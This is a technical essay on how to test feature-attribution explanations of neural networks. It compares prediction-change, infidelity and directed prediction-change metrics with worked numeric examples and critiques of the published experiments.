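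Ancona and colleagues measured how close real networks come to this ideal. For each n, they removed 100 random sets of n features from an input and computed the correlation between the drops in score and the summed attributions of the removed features, then averaged the result over a thousand inputs per dataset. With a shallow network that classified film reviews, the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n and the methods gave equivalent results. The network was therefore processing each word almost independently of the others. With Inception V3, a deep network for photographs, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a change in score.

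Theorem 1 is therefore a good guide to the shallow text model but guarantees nothing for the deep image model. In a network with interactions, even between two contribution methods, the one that changes the score more can switch during a single test. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from a handwritten zero, removing them in occlusion's order changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the order from Integrated Gradients had changed it more. They explain that occlusion measures each pixel in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better captures the combined effect of many pixels.

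### The test on credit records and skin images

Iselborn and colleagues checked these predictions on two datasets. One has 8,290 credit records with 20 features each, labelled by whether the borrower repaid a home equity loan. The other has 77,227 photographs of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign. They standardised both datasets and trained a linear model and a deep network on each. The deep network had seven hidden layers for the credit data and was InceptionV1 for the images.

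The four models differ in accuracy. On the credit data, the linear model is 73.4% accurate and the deep network 73.0%. On the images, the deep network reaches 88.3% and the linear model 69.3%, which is worse than always answering "benign", since about 80% of the images are benign. Low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, because an attribution is supposed to describe the model as it is, and the gradient describes a bad linear model as exactly as a good one.

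The experiment covers seven attribution methods:

- Integrated Gradients and DeepLiftSHAP are baseline-oriented.
- The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are the local methods described earlier.
- VarGrad is also local. It uses the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the input, where SmoothGrad uses the average.
- Guided backpropagation, the last of the local methods, computes a gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

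Random numbers serve as a reference explanation on both datasets, and edge detectors serve as a second one on the images.

Most methods have settings that affect the result, so Iselborn and colleagues tried 4,744 combinations of settings. LIME accounts for 4,530 of these because it has many settings. Integrated Gradients has eight combinations per model and the gradient has one. The test overwrote features with the dataset mean in 20 steps, with one feature per step on the credit data and about 2,500 pixels per step on the images. The final score is the early-weighted ABPC.

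On all four models, the baseline-oriented methods scored higher than the rest. The gradient scored only slightly higher than random attributions, even on the linear models, where it is exactly right. This matches the prediction from the calculation for standardised data and a mean baseline.

The linear models provide less independent evidence about local methods than the number of methods suggests, because four of the five methods give only two distinct results. SmoothGrad averages a gradient that never changes, so it returns the gradient. Guided backpropagation alters only the network's nonlinear units, and a linear model has none, so it returns the gradient too. VarGrad computes the variance of the gradient, which is zero here, so it gives every feature the same attribution and their order is random.

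A second experiment isolates the cause more clearly. Many baseline-oriented methods compute a vector z and then multiply each entry by the feature's distance from the baseline, so that aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)·zᵢ. In Integrated Gradients, zᵢ is the average slope along the path from the baseline to the input. Leaving out the multiplication turns a contribution into something like a slope. Nothing else about the method changes, so any difference in the score must come from the distances. Iselborn and colleagues tested this with Integrated Gradients and DeepLiftSHAP on all four models, and the versions without the multiplication consistently scored lower.

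For a linear model, leaving out the multiplication gives exactly the gradient. The method's score then drops from the best possible to roughly random, although both versions are correct and either can be computed from the other. For a deep network, leaving it out gives an average slope over a long path rather than the slope at the input, so Iselborn and colleagues call the result "pseudo-local". The deep-network results therefore show that the distances matter there too, but not how the test would score the best possible local attribution.

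The gradient's low scores are harder to interpret on the deep networks than on the linear models. The gradient is still the correct slope at the input, but the slope may change a short distance away. A low score could come from the missing distances or from a slope that describes too small a neighbourhood to be useful, and prediction change can't distinguish these causes. The case against the test therefore rests mainly on the linear models, where the missing distances are the only possible cause.

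The experiments also don't show that contributions are better explanations. The test replaces features with their dataset means. Integrated Gradients uses the mean as one of its baselines, and DeepLiftSHAP compares the input with a sample of other records, which for a linear model is equivalent to using the mean if the sample is representative. When the method and the test use the same baseline, the method's success on a linear model follows from arithmetic.

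The three-feature model shows how much the test result depends on this match. If the model, the attributions and the input (3, 5, −1) stay the same, but the test overwrites features with (5, 0, −3) instead of zeros, the score goes from 7 to −2 over a full run, and a random order has an average AOPC of 4.5. The contributions relative to zero, (6, 5, −4), had the highest possible AOPC when the test used zeros. Their order now produces the scores 7, 11, 6 and −2, for an AOPC of 1.5, the lowest possible. The gradient, previously far below random, now gets 5.25, which is above random.

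### Does the gradient deserve its low score?

A defender of prediction change could reply that the test needs no repair, because slopes are not contributions and should score low. Samek and colleagues took this position when they introduced AOPC, adding that changing the pixels a gradient highlights lowers the classifier's score only if they are moved in a very particular direction.

Some authors add that people ought to want contributions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the effect of turning a feature off "a much more natural question to seek explanations for" than the effect of changing it infinitesimally. It also acknowledges that the gradient has well-understood properties and needs no reference value, which is hard to choose well.

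Experiments support separating the two uses. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) generated artificial data from known formulas, so they knew each feature's true contribution to each outcome. They trained networks on these data and compared the attributions with the true contributions. In one example the outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise. For X₁, X₂ and X₄, the gradient was close to 1 on every one of the 1,000 test inputs. That is the correct slope, but because it hardly varies between inputs, it gives almost no information about the features' contributions, which do vary. In larger simulations with 200 networks each, the correlation between gradients and true contributions was around zero for continuous features.

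Koenen and Wright then gave the same methods a different task. Of 20 features, only ten affected the outcome, and the methods had to pick out those ten. With linear effects, the gradient did this almost perfectly, even when the network had little training data. Integrated Gradients with a mean baseline did noticeably worse. A feature that happens to lie at its mean has a contribution of zero relative to the mean, however heavily the model relies on it. Prediction change has the same blind spot, since overwriting such a feature with the mean changes nothing. (Shapley-based methods were also reliable on this task, and they beat the gradient when the effects were nonlinear and there was plenty of data.)

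The defender is right that a slope is a poor substitute for a contribution, but if so, a low score is no evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. Researchers commonly present prediction change as a measure of faithfulness and use it to rank local and baseline-oriented methods in one table. A reader who sees the gradient near the bottom of such a table would naturally conclude that it describes the model badly, which would be false for a linear model.

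The reader might also choose the wrong method as a result. For example, suppose a score depends on one feature, with s(x) = x(4 − x), a baseline of 0 and an input of 3. Removing the feature lowers the score from 3 to 0, so its contribution is +3, but the slope at 3 is −2. If this were a loan score, an applicant who saw the +3 might try to raise the feature further, and at a value of 4 the score would be 0.

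Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's score at the input and its average score at the baseline, and which treat each feature separately when the features don't interact. If the possible models are as flexible as neural networks, a user who tries to infer from such an attribution whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score near the input is not guaranteed to do better than guessing, whatever rule they use to read it.

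The proof alters a model far from the input. Because the attributions have to account for the whole difference from the baseline, changing the model between the baseline and the input can give a feature any attribution without affecting the model's behaviour near the input. Two models can then have the same attribution for a feature even though, near the input, increasing that feature raises one model's output and lowers the other's. Altering the model far away doesn't affect the gradient at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for small enough changes to the input, the gradient always reveals whether the model is sensitive to a feature.

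The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions might do better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on eight datasets, with ten networks and 20 inputs for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether the attributions indicated which direction raised the score. They also tested whether the attributions identified the features to which the score was most sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on both tasks. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images. For changes that aren't tiny, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead.

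For complex models, prediction change misjudges slopes partly because it moves features so far. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a "no free lunch" theorem for explanations that approximate a complex model with a simple one. No matter how accurate the approximation is on one neighbourhood of the input, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least as big as the smallest worst-case error that any simple model of that kind could achieve over all inputs. An explanation that is accurate close to the input can therefore fail at the baseline, as the gradient of 1 − max(0, 1 − x) does at x = 2. Users who care about the effect of removing a feature should know this.

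But for a linear model that unavoidable error is zero, since a linear explanation fits it exactly. The gradient then correctly predicts the effect of every removal, however large. In the three-feature example, x₃ has a slope of 4 and moves up by 1, so the score should rise by 4, and it does. The same multiplication works for x₁ and x₂. Prediction change never compares the predicted changes in score with the actual ones, because it uses the gradient only to decide which feature to remove next.

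## Can the claim of a local explanation be tested directly?

A local attribution implies that if feature i decreases by a small amount, the score should drop by aᵢ times that amount. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) introduced infidelity, a metric that compares such predicted changes with the actual change in the model's score.

To compute it, a researcher draws a random perturbation I, with one number per feature, and subtracts it from the input. The attribution predicts that the score will drop by I·a, the sum of each feature's attribution times its perturbation. Running the model on x − I gives the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the two, so lower is better:

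infidelity = E[(I·a − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

The model s(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃ from before has a score of 7 at the input (3, 5, −1). Subtracting the perturbation I = (0.1, −0.2, 0.3) gives the altered input (2.9, 5.2, −1.3), which has a score of 5.8, a drop of 1.2. The gradient (2, 1, 4) predicts a drop of 0.2 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.2. This prediction is exact, as it would be for any other perturbation, so the gradient's infidelity is zero. Under the prediction change test, the same gradient had an AOPC far below that of a random order.

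### The perturbations determine the best explanation

A nonlinear model may have no attribution with zero infidelity, but one usually comes closest. To find it, one fits a linear regression, without an intercept, that predicts the drops in score from the perturbations. The coefficients are the best attribution. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a generalised least-squares solution. The best attribution depends on which perturbations are used, and Yeh and colleagues prove that three familiar methods are each optimal for a different choice of perturbations.

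The function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, is enough to show all three:

- If the perturbations are tiny steps in one feature at a time, the best attribution is the gradient. Here it is (1, 0), because a small change to the larger value has no effect.
- If each perturbation removes one feature, the best attribution becomes single-feature occlusion once we multiply it by the input. Either removal lowers the score by 1, so the result is (1, 1).
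- If the perturbations remove random sets of features, with probabilities taken from the theory of Shapley values, the result after the same multiplication is the Shapley value. The weight on removing everything is infinite, so the attributions have to add up to the total drop of 1. The pair closest to (1, 1) that does so is (½, ½).

A single fixed perturbation isn't enough to identify an explanation. If the test only moves from the input to the baseline, any attribution whose entries add up to the total drop (again after multiplication by the input) has zero infidelity. For the minimum function, both (½, ½) and (100, −99) have zero infidelity.

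An infidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the perturbations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example with four features and a model score of 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, so the attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) has zero infidelity for single removals. But the features interact, so removing the first two together lowers the score by 14, while removing the last two together lowers it by 19. Of the three attributions in the example, the one with zero infidelity does worst on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither result is a measurement error. The metrics test different claims, and one has to decide which claim the explanation should support.

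Yeh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained two classifiers on images with a picture in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half the model was using. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that was optimal for removing one half of the image, and between 47% and 53% of the time, about chance, with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. This is some evidence that low infidelity makes an explanation useful, but there were only 32 answers per method, and the perturbations matched the question people had to answer.

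### Slopes and contributions need different tests

Back in the three-feature model, suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every feature. For a linear model with slopes wᵢ, infidelity is then

0.2² · Σ(aᵢ − wᵢ)²

The contributions (6, 5, −4) differ from the slopes by 4, 4 and −8, so their infidelity is 0.04 × 96 = 3.84. An attribution of all zeros has an infidelity of 0.04 × 21 = 0.84, so by this measure it is better than one that correctly divides the score among the features.

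The cause is a mismatch of units. A contribution is already an amount of score, so multiplying it by a change in the input doesn't predict anything. The right way to test contributions is to remove features and add up their attributions. The next table compares the two tests. In the second, each perturbation removes one of the three features at random.

| Attribution | Small noise, prediction I·a | One removal, prediction aᵢ |
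|---|---|---|
| Slopes (2, 1, 4) | 0 | 32 |
| Contributions (6, 5, −4) | 3.84 | 0 |
| All zeros | 0.84 | 25.7 |
| Random numbers (average) | 0.96 | 26.7 |

Each correct explanation scores perfectly on its own test, but on the other test it scores worse than both zeros and random numbers (normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Yeh and colleagues accordingly say that the two kinds of explanation "should be compared separately", and they report them in separate tables.

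The *Metrics* page for Captum, a library of explanation tools, tells users to set a flag for the kind of explanation they are testing. For contributions, the library divides each perturbation by the feature's distance from its baseline, so that a full removal counts as 1. If a user sets the flag wrongly, the program will still return a number, but it will be the result of the test for the other kind of explanation.

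Another remedy is to rescale each attribution before testing it. Yeh and colleagues multiply it by whichever constant β gives the lowest infidelity:

β = E[(I·a)(s(x) − s(x − I))] / E[(I·a)²]

With small noise, β for the contributions is 1/77, and their infidelity falls from 3.84 to just under 0.84. They still score badly, as they should on a test of slopes, but they no longer score worse than the empty attribution. No attribution can, because β could always be zero.

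But β can be negative, so rescaling can give a perfect score to an attribution with every sign wrong. For example, β = −1 turns the attribution (−2, −1, −4) into the gradient. Captum leaves rescaling off by default. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses it so that infidelity depends on an attribution's direction rather than its arbitrary scale.

The choice of score matters even for purely local methods if the attribution and the test use different scores. Iselborn and colleagues explain logits but test on probabilities. When a logit changes slightly, the probability changes by at most a quarter as much, so the logit's gradient predicts changes that are at least four times too large. Without rescaling, the gradient's infidelity for small perturbations would be at least nine times that of an empty explanation.

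In their experiments, however, some LIME settings regularised the linear model so heavily that the explanations were empty, with every attribution close to zero. These settings had the worst infidelity of all LIME settings on all four models, as one would expect if the software rescaled the attributions. Iselborn and colleagues object to this result because users can easily see that an empty explanation has failed but might believe a wrong one that looks plausible. An empty explanation can thus rank above a correct list of contributions or below every alternative, depending on how the researcher scales the attributions.

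### What correlation gains and loses

A correlation coefficient also removes the scale but keeps the sign. The DFKI catalogue groups infidelity with several correlation metrics, including the test that Ancona and colleagues built on Sensitivity-n. Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt and colleagues introduced in 2020, also correlates the summed attributions of removed features with the drops in score, but it fixes the number of features removed and allows any baseline. The evaluation in *VARSHAP* (2025), for example, used 100 random sets of six features.

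Because a correlation is always between −1 and 1, researchers can compare it across models whose scores have different units. Doubling an attribution doesn't affect the correlation, but reversing every sign changes a 1 into −1. An empty explanation gets no score, since a correlation is undefined when one of its two quantities never varies.

Rescaled infidelity is closely related. For a linear model and zero-mean noise, it equals the infidelity of the empty explanation times 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the predicted and actual drops. Because r is squared, a reversed explanation looks perfect.

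These metrics are only as local as the perturbations they use. In the three-feature model, removing one feature at a time gives the contributions a correlation of 1 and the gradient a correlation of −0.91. A researcher using faithfulness correlation this way would therefore misjudge the gradient as badly as one using prediction change. If the researcher instead correlates I·a with the drops caused by small noise, the gradient gets a correlation of 1 and the contributions get 0.02.

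A test that removes the same number of features each time also can't detect a constant added to every attribution. Adding 100 to each attribution raises every sum by the same amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The attributions (6, 5, −4) and (106, 105, 96) therefore get the same score, even though x₃ counts against the class only in the first.

Ignoring scale also means ignoring real errors. An applicant who wants to know how much a loan score will rise needs the right slope. A slope ten times too steep is useless for this, even if the features are ranked perfectly. In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the scale of the attribution and divide infidelity by the variance of the perturbations. For the linear model above, this division turns the infidelity of 3.84 back into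 96, the squared distance between the attribution and the true slopes.

Hammer and colleagues compared this scaled infidelity with metrics based on how an attribution ranks the features. On one artificial dataset with nonlinear effects, random attributions scored 0.56 on a ranking-based faithfulness metric and the real methods scored 0.61 to 0.66, with overlapping confidence intervals. Scaled infidelity separated them clearly, with 6.00 for random attributions and 0.09 to 1.61 for the real methods. The paper's own method scored lowest, as expected, because its training penalises almost the same error. That doesn't explain the gap between random attributions and LIME, which scored 0.43.

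### How many perturbations are enough?

Infidelity is an average over random perturbations, so its value changes from run to run. With Gaussian noise on a linear model, for any attribution other than the gradient, the standard error after n perturbations is √(2/n) times the true value. The error is 45% with 10 perturbations, 32% with 20 and about 6% with 640. Averaging over many inputs reduces it further if each input gets its own perturbations.

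Captum and another library, Quantus, use 10 perturbations per input by default. Yeh and colleagues used 1,000 on each of 50 inputs.

Iselborn and colleagues measured the sampling error on their skin images. They generated 640 perturbations and ran the model on the altered images. They then computed infidelity from random selections of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 or 640 perturbations, 64 times for each size, and used the spread of the 64 results to estimate the error. The error bands of the different attribution methods overlapped strongly and often included each other's averages, so the methods were hard to tell apart without many perturbations. The true error is larger than this estimate because large selections from the same 640 perturbations share most of their members.

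The scores were also very close together. For the deep network on skin images, the infidelities of 1,536 LIME settings differed by less than 1%, so a small sampling error is enough to change their order.

Two methods may still be distinguishable when their bands overlap. If researchers test every method on the same perturbations, a perturbation that moves the score a lot tends to raise all the infidelities together. The difference between two methods can then be much more certain than either infidelity. Checking this requires an estimate of the error of the difference itself.

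More perturbations help, but each one requires running the model. Iselborn and colleagues used 1,280 perturbations per credit record and 640 per skin image, and to keep the computation manageable they tested only 3,072 of the 11,487 images in their validation set.

### How small is a local change?

The size of the perturbations has to be chosen too, and for a curved function it can decide the result. Take s(x) = x(4 − x) at x = 3, where the slope is −2. If I is the perturbation, the gradient predicts a drop of −2I and the actual drop is −2I + I², which leaves a gap of I². With Gaussian noise, the infidelities are:

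| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0048 | 3 | 48 |
| Empty explanation | 0.165 | 7 | 64 |
| Ratio | 3% | 43% | 75% |

Yeh and colleagues derive a general bound showing that the gradient's infidelity is at most proportional to the fourth power of the perturbation's size times the square of the model's curvature. So for any smooth model, the gradient's infidelity gets arbitrarily close to zero if the perturbations are small enough. With perturbations that small, the test mostly checks whether the software has computed the derivative correctly. This gives the gradient the same kind of built-in advantage that contributions have under prediction change.

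A correct derivative may also be of little use. Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two features whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), so the second feature seems irrelevant. But raising that feature to 15.9 increases the function from 16 to 18. SmoothGrad with a very wide neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5), a better guide to changes of that size. In their experiment on handwritten digits, widening SmoothGrad's neighbourhood first lowered its infidelity and then raised it.

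The size of the change made to the input varies widely in practice. Captum's example code uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.003, *FRInGe* (2026) uses 0.02, and Iselborn and colleagues use 0.2, though these numbers aren't strictly comparable because the inputs have different scales. Quantus by default replaces patches of the input with black, which is a large change. Even Yeh and colleagues tested their local explanations of digits by replacing the whole image with a noisy black one. The infidelity scores from that test, 4.12 for the gradient and 1.84 for SmoothGrad, are therefore poor evidence of how well either describes the model close to the input.

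Recent work gives reasons for and against using smaller neighbourhoods. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), the measured error of linear explanations fell as the neighbourhood shrank, except on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, where the model seemed to have little local structure. Hammer and colleagues argue against exact gradients because a deep network's slope can fluctuate rapidly and so reflect noise rather than a trend. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a related result for models with bounded slopes: a gradient is informative if and only if one also knows that it stays similar at nearby inputs.

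*Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025) argues that a neighbourhood should follow the distribution of the data as well as stay close to the input, since a nearby input can still be one that would never occur. Hammer and colleagues take a similar approach in training, creating neighbours by moving part of the way from the input towards other examples of the same class.

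*ABLE* (2025), a method that fits local models, tries five values for the radius of the neighbourhood, from 0.2 to 1.0. That is reasonable for building an explanation, but a researcher who picks a test's radius by its results can favour almost any method. It would be better to base the radius on how the explanation will be used. If a loan applicant could realistically change a feature by 10%, the test should cover changes of up to 10%. Reporting infidelity as a share of the empty explanation's, as in the last row of the table, would also show whether the attribution predicts anything at that radius. Each radius tested requires new perturbations and new runs of the model.

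## Does adding direction repair prediction change?

Infidelity tests slopes directly, but it can take hundreds of model runs per input. Iselborn and colleagues designed directed prediction change (DPC) to test the same property with the few dozen runs of an ordinary removal test. DPC keeps the removal procedure the same and changes only how each step counts.

The gradient does badly on prediction change because its ranking leaves out each feature's distance from the baseline, and both the sign and the size of that distance matter. DPC addresses the sign. If step t removes feature i, then

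DPC_t = sign(aᵢ) · sign(perturbation of xᵢ) · PC_t

where the sign is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. If a step removes several features together, one adds up their attributions and adds up their perturbations before taking the signs. As with prediction change, faithful explanations should produce low values early in the MoRF order, and the final score is again the early-weighted ABPC, so higher is better.

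In the three-feature model, for example, overwriting x₃ raises the score, as the gradient predicts, but prediction change penalises the gradient for the rise. A factor of −1 would reward the gradient instead.

Iselborn and colleagues motivate the formula with four cases in which increasing a feature raises the score. The attribution is either positive, which is correct, or negative, which is incorrect, and the perturbation that removes the feature either raises or lowers its value. They conclude that prediction change judges the attribution correctly only when the attribution and the perturbation have the same sign. Multiplying the prediction change by both signs reverses its sign in the other two cases.

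### Results on credit records and skin images

The experiments use the same four models and 4,744 settings as before. Under prediction change, Integrated Gradients and DeepLiftSHAP had scored better with their final multiplication by the distance from the baseline, but under DPC they scored better without it, though less clearly on images. Iselborn and colleagues report that the gradient scored substantially better than the other methods on the linear models under DPC. On the linear credit model, DeepLiftSHAP often scored below random numbers.

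The methods' scores overlapped more on the deep networks. Random numbers generally scored worse than most methods, which Iselborn and colleagues take as a sign that all the methods capture something about the model's local behaviour.

They also used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether DPC agrees with infidelity when the noise is small. Better attributions have lower infidelity and higher DPC, so a negative correlation means the two measures agree. They analysed LIME separately because it has so many settings.

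| Model | Correlation without LIME | Correlation for LIME alone | LIME settings in the Pareto set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 | 9 of 729 |
| Credit, deep | −0.42 | 0.70 | 21 of 729 |
| Skin, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 | 11 of 1,536 |
| Skin, deep | −0.42 | −0.64 | 13 of 1,536 |

The correlations without LIME all have the right sign, but on linear models they are based on few distinct explanations. Of the 46 settings for the linear credit model, 23 produce the same explanation, the gradient. These are the gradient method itself, guided backpropagation, five versions of SmoothGrad, and the 16 versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLiftSHAP that leave out the multiplication. The correlation of −0.71 therefore largely reflects whether both metrics rank the gradient ahead of the other explanations.

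The last column gives the size of the Pareto set, which contains the LIME settings that no other setting beats on one metric while at least matching them on the other. If the two metrics ranked the settings independently, this set would contain about 7 of 729 settings on average, or about 8 of 1,536. If the rankings agreed perfectly, it would contain one. All four observed sets are larger than the chance figure, so they are not evidence of agreement, although Iselborn and colleagues read their small size as strong agreement about which settings are best.

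For LIME, the metrics order the settings in nearly opposite ways on the deep credit network (0.70) and are almost unrelated on the linear image model (−0.07). Iselborn and colleagues suspect a combination of unusual settings and very similar infidelities, but they don't report recomputing the correlations without the unusual settings or with more perturbations, so this remains a conjecture. Sampling error in such similar infidelities would also pull a correlation towards zero, which might explain the −0.07 but not the 0.70.

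The unusual settings, which return almost empty explanations, could help explain the 0.70. These explanations have the worst infidelity but a DPC near zero. For the deep credit network, LIME's plotted DPC scores run from about −0.00025 to 0.00005, so zero is close to the top. Settings that are worst on one metric and near the best on the other raise the correlation. Iselborn and colleagues prefer DPC partly because they say it moves empty explanations towards the bottom of the ranking, but on this network it seems to move them towards the top.

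On the linear image model, some other LIME settings got very good infidelity scores. These settings fill hidden patches with the dataset's mean, whereas those with the highest DPC use the image's own mean. Iselborn and colleagues argue that using the image's own mean is a more local change, so DPC must be right. This is easy to check by comparing each LIME explanation with the model's weights, which are the correct slopes for a linear model, but the paper reports no such comparison.

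The clearest advantage of DPC is its speed. On skin images it needs 40 runs of the model (20 steps in each removal order), compared with 640 for infidelity. The median time for the deep image network fell from 5,714 seconds to 577, a speedup of 9.91. This is less than the 16-fold reduction in runs because the infidelity software processes its runs in more efficient batches. Prediction change and DPC can share runs, while infidelity needs a separate set of perturbations for contributions. Iselborn and colleagues therefore estimate a speedup of about 20 for testing both kinds of explanation.

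DPC also has no sampling error, so it gives the same score on every run. It has been called trustworthy for this reason, but a repeatable score can still be wrong.

### Which direction does the formula mean?

The paper prints πₜ(x)ᵢ, the feature's value after removal, where the formula above has "perturbation of xᵢ". The experiments use a baseline of zero, so this value would always be zero, and so would every DPC. The formula must instead refer to a change, which could be bᵢ − xᵢ, the amount that removal adds to the feature, or xᵢ − bᵢ, the amount it subtracts. Switching between them reverses the sign of every final score.

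The phrase "perturbation direction" suggests bᵢ − xᵢ. But the paper's formula for infidelity subtracts the altered input from the original, as Shanklin and colleagues also do, and this corresponds to xᵢ − bᵢ. So does the statement that faithful explanations have low DPCs. For the gradient of a linear model, using xᵢ − bᵢ gives

DPC = −|wᵢ| · |xᵢ − bᵢ|

which is never positive, while bᵢ − xᵢ makes it never negative.

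The four cases don't settle the question, because they contradict the paper's equation for prediction change, which subtracts the old score from the new one. In case (iii), the attribution is positive, the feature decreases, and the score falls, so the prediction change is negative. The case passes the test, because removing a feature with a positive attribution should lower the score. But the paper calls the prediction change positive and lists the case as a failure. Case (i) has the same error.

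If PC were instead the size of the drop, it would be positive in both cases, and multiplying it by the sign of bᵢ − xᵢ would give the same DPC as the printed equation does with xᵢ − bᵢ. So the two errors might cancel out in the software. Iselborn and colleagues posted the paper in November 2025 without a link to code, and they do not appear to have posted a revised version.

The paper has no worked example, so the calculations from here on are not its authors' own. They treat each curve as a running sum of DPCs, just as the ordinary perturbation curve adds up prediction changes, and they use the plain ABPC. For the model s(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃ with input (3, 5, −1) and a baseline of zero, the gradient removes x₃ first, then x₁ and x₂. With xᵢ − bᵢ, the DPCs are −4, −6 and −5:

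| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF running sum | 0 | −4 | −10 | −15 |
| LeRF running sum | 0 | −5 | −11 | −15 |
| LeRF minus MoRF | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The ABPC is −2/4 = −0.5. The same calculation for other attributions gives:

| Attribution | Prediction change | DPC with xᵢ − bᵢ | DPC with bᵢ − xᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (2, 1, 4) | −4.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contributions (6, 5, −4) | 5 | 5 | −5 |
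| Random numbers (average) | 0 | 3.75 | −3.75 |

The early weighting of Šimić and colleagues would change the size of these numbers but not their signs or order.

With bᵢ − xᵢ, the gradient ranks first, as it does in the paper's results for linear models. But this version fails on an even simpler model, s(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ with input (1, 1). Both features are the same distance above the baseline, so the gradient (1, 2) gets the best possible score on ordinary prediction change. Its DPCs in the MoRF order are 2 and then 1, which gives running sums of 0, 2, 3. In the LeRF order the running sums are 0, 1, 3, so its ABPC is −1/3. The attribution (2, 1), which ranks the features in the wrong order, scores higher, at 1/3.

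Using xᵢ − bᵢ swaps these two scores, so the gradient correctly comes first. In the three-feature model, this version also raises the gradient's score from −4.5 to −0.5, but the contributions still score 5 and random numbers average 3.75. The correct gradient therefore ranks last, even though this version was designed to test slopes. Neither version reliably identifies a correct gradient, even in a linear model.

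### The sign of the attribution causes a new problem

Random numbers score so well because giving an attribution the wrong sign can raise its DPC. All three slopes in the model are positive, so a negative attribution is a mistake. The lowest of three random numbers is negative seven times out of eight. When it is, the factor sign(aᵢ) turns that feature's DPC from negative to positive. LeRF removes this feature first, so the LeRF curve rises early, which increases the ABPC.

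The factor also makes the score depend on which class the researcher explains. In a two-class classifier, like those in the paper, any change that raises one class's probability lowers the other's by the same amount. Switching the explained class therefore flips the sign of every prediction change, and for methods such as the gradient and Integrated Gradients it also flips the sign of every attribution. In a linear model, these two flips cancel and each feature's DPC stays the same. But the switch also reverses the feature ranking, which swaps the MoRF and LeRF curves and changes the sign of the ABPC.

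In the example, explaining the other class changes the gradient from −0.5 to 0.5 and the contributions from 5 to −5, just as changing the sign convention would. An average that counted both classes equally would be zero for both methods. Ordinary prediction change doesn't have this problem, because reversing both the ranking and the score changes gives the same ABPC for either class.

Ranking features by the absolute value of their attributions would avoid the problem. Random numbers would then average zero, though the gradient would still get −0.5 and the contributions 5. But Iselborn and colleagues describe an order in which the first removal causes the largest drop in score and the last causes the smallest drop or the largest rise, which requires ranking by signed values.

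For that kind of ranking, the simpler correction is to drop sign(aᵢ) from the formula and multiply by the sign of xᵢ − bᵢ alone. This is enough because, by the paper's equation, prediction change scores a feature correctly when removal lowers its value and incorrectly when removal raises it, whatever the sign of the attribution. With this correction, random attributions score zero on average in the example, and the score is the same for both classes. The gradient still gets −0.5, while the contributions get 1.

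### A sign can't correct a size

The remaining gap is due to how far features are from their baselines. Multiplying a prediction change by 1 or −1 doesn't change its size, so a feature far from its baseline still moves the score more than one close to it.

If x₃ is 1 instead of −1, all three features lie above the baseline. The sign of xᵢ − bᵢ is then positive for every feature, so DPC is identical to prediction change. On both tests, the gradient scores −0.5 and the contributions (6, 5, 4) score 1.

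Over a dataset, this failure can partly average out. If the features are standardised and normally distributed, each lies about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean on average. With the simpler correction, removing feature i then changes the directed score by −0.8wᵢ on average, so no fixed removal order scores better than the gradient's. The correction could therefore help compare methods across many inputs. On any single input, though, ranking by wᵢ·|xᵢ − bᵢ| scores at least as well as ranking by the slopes.

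Correcting the size as well requires dividing by the distance. A variant of the removal test in DFKI's catalogue divides the drop in performance by the difference between the inputs, though its stated purpose is to reduce distribution shift. In a linear model, dividing each prediction change by the signed difference xᵢ − bᵢ gives −wᵢ. The gradient's ABPC in the three-feature example then rises to 1.5, the highest possible, while the contributions get −1 and random numbers average zero.

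This division is undefined for a feature at its baseline, because the distance is zero. For a feature very close to its baseline, a tiny error in the score becomes a large error in the result. In a curved model, the division also gives the average slope between the baseline and the input instead of the slope at the input. For s(x) = x(4 − x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the average slope is 1, while the slope at the input is −2.

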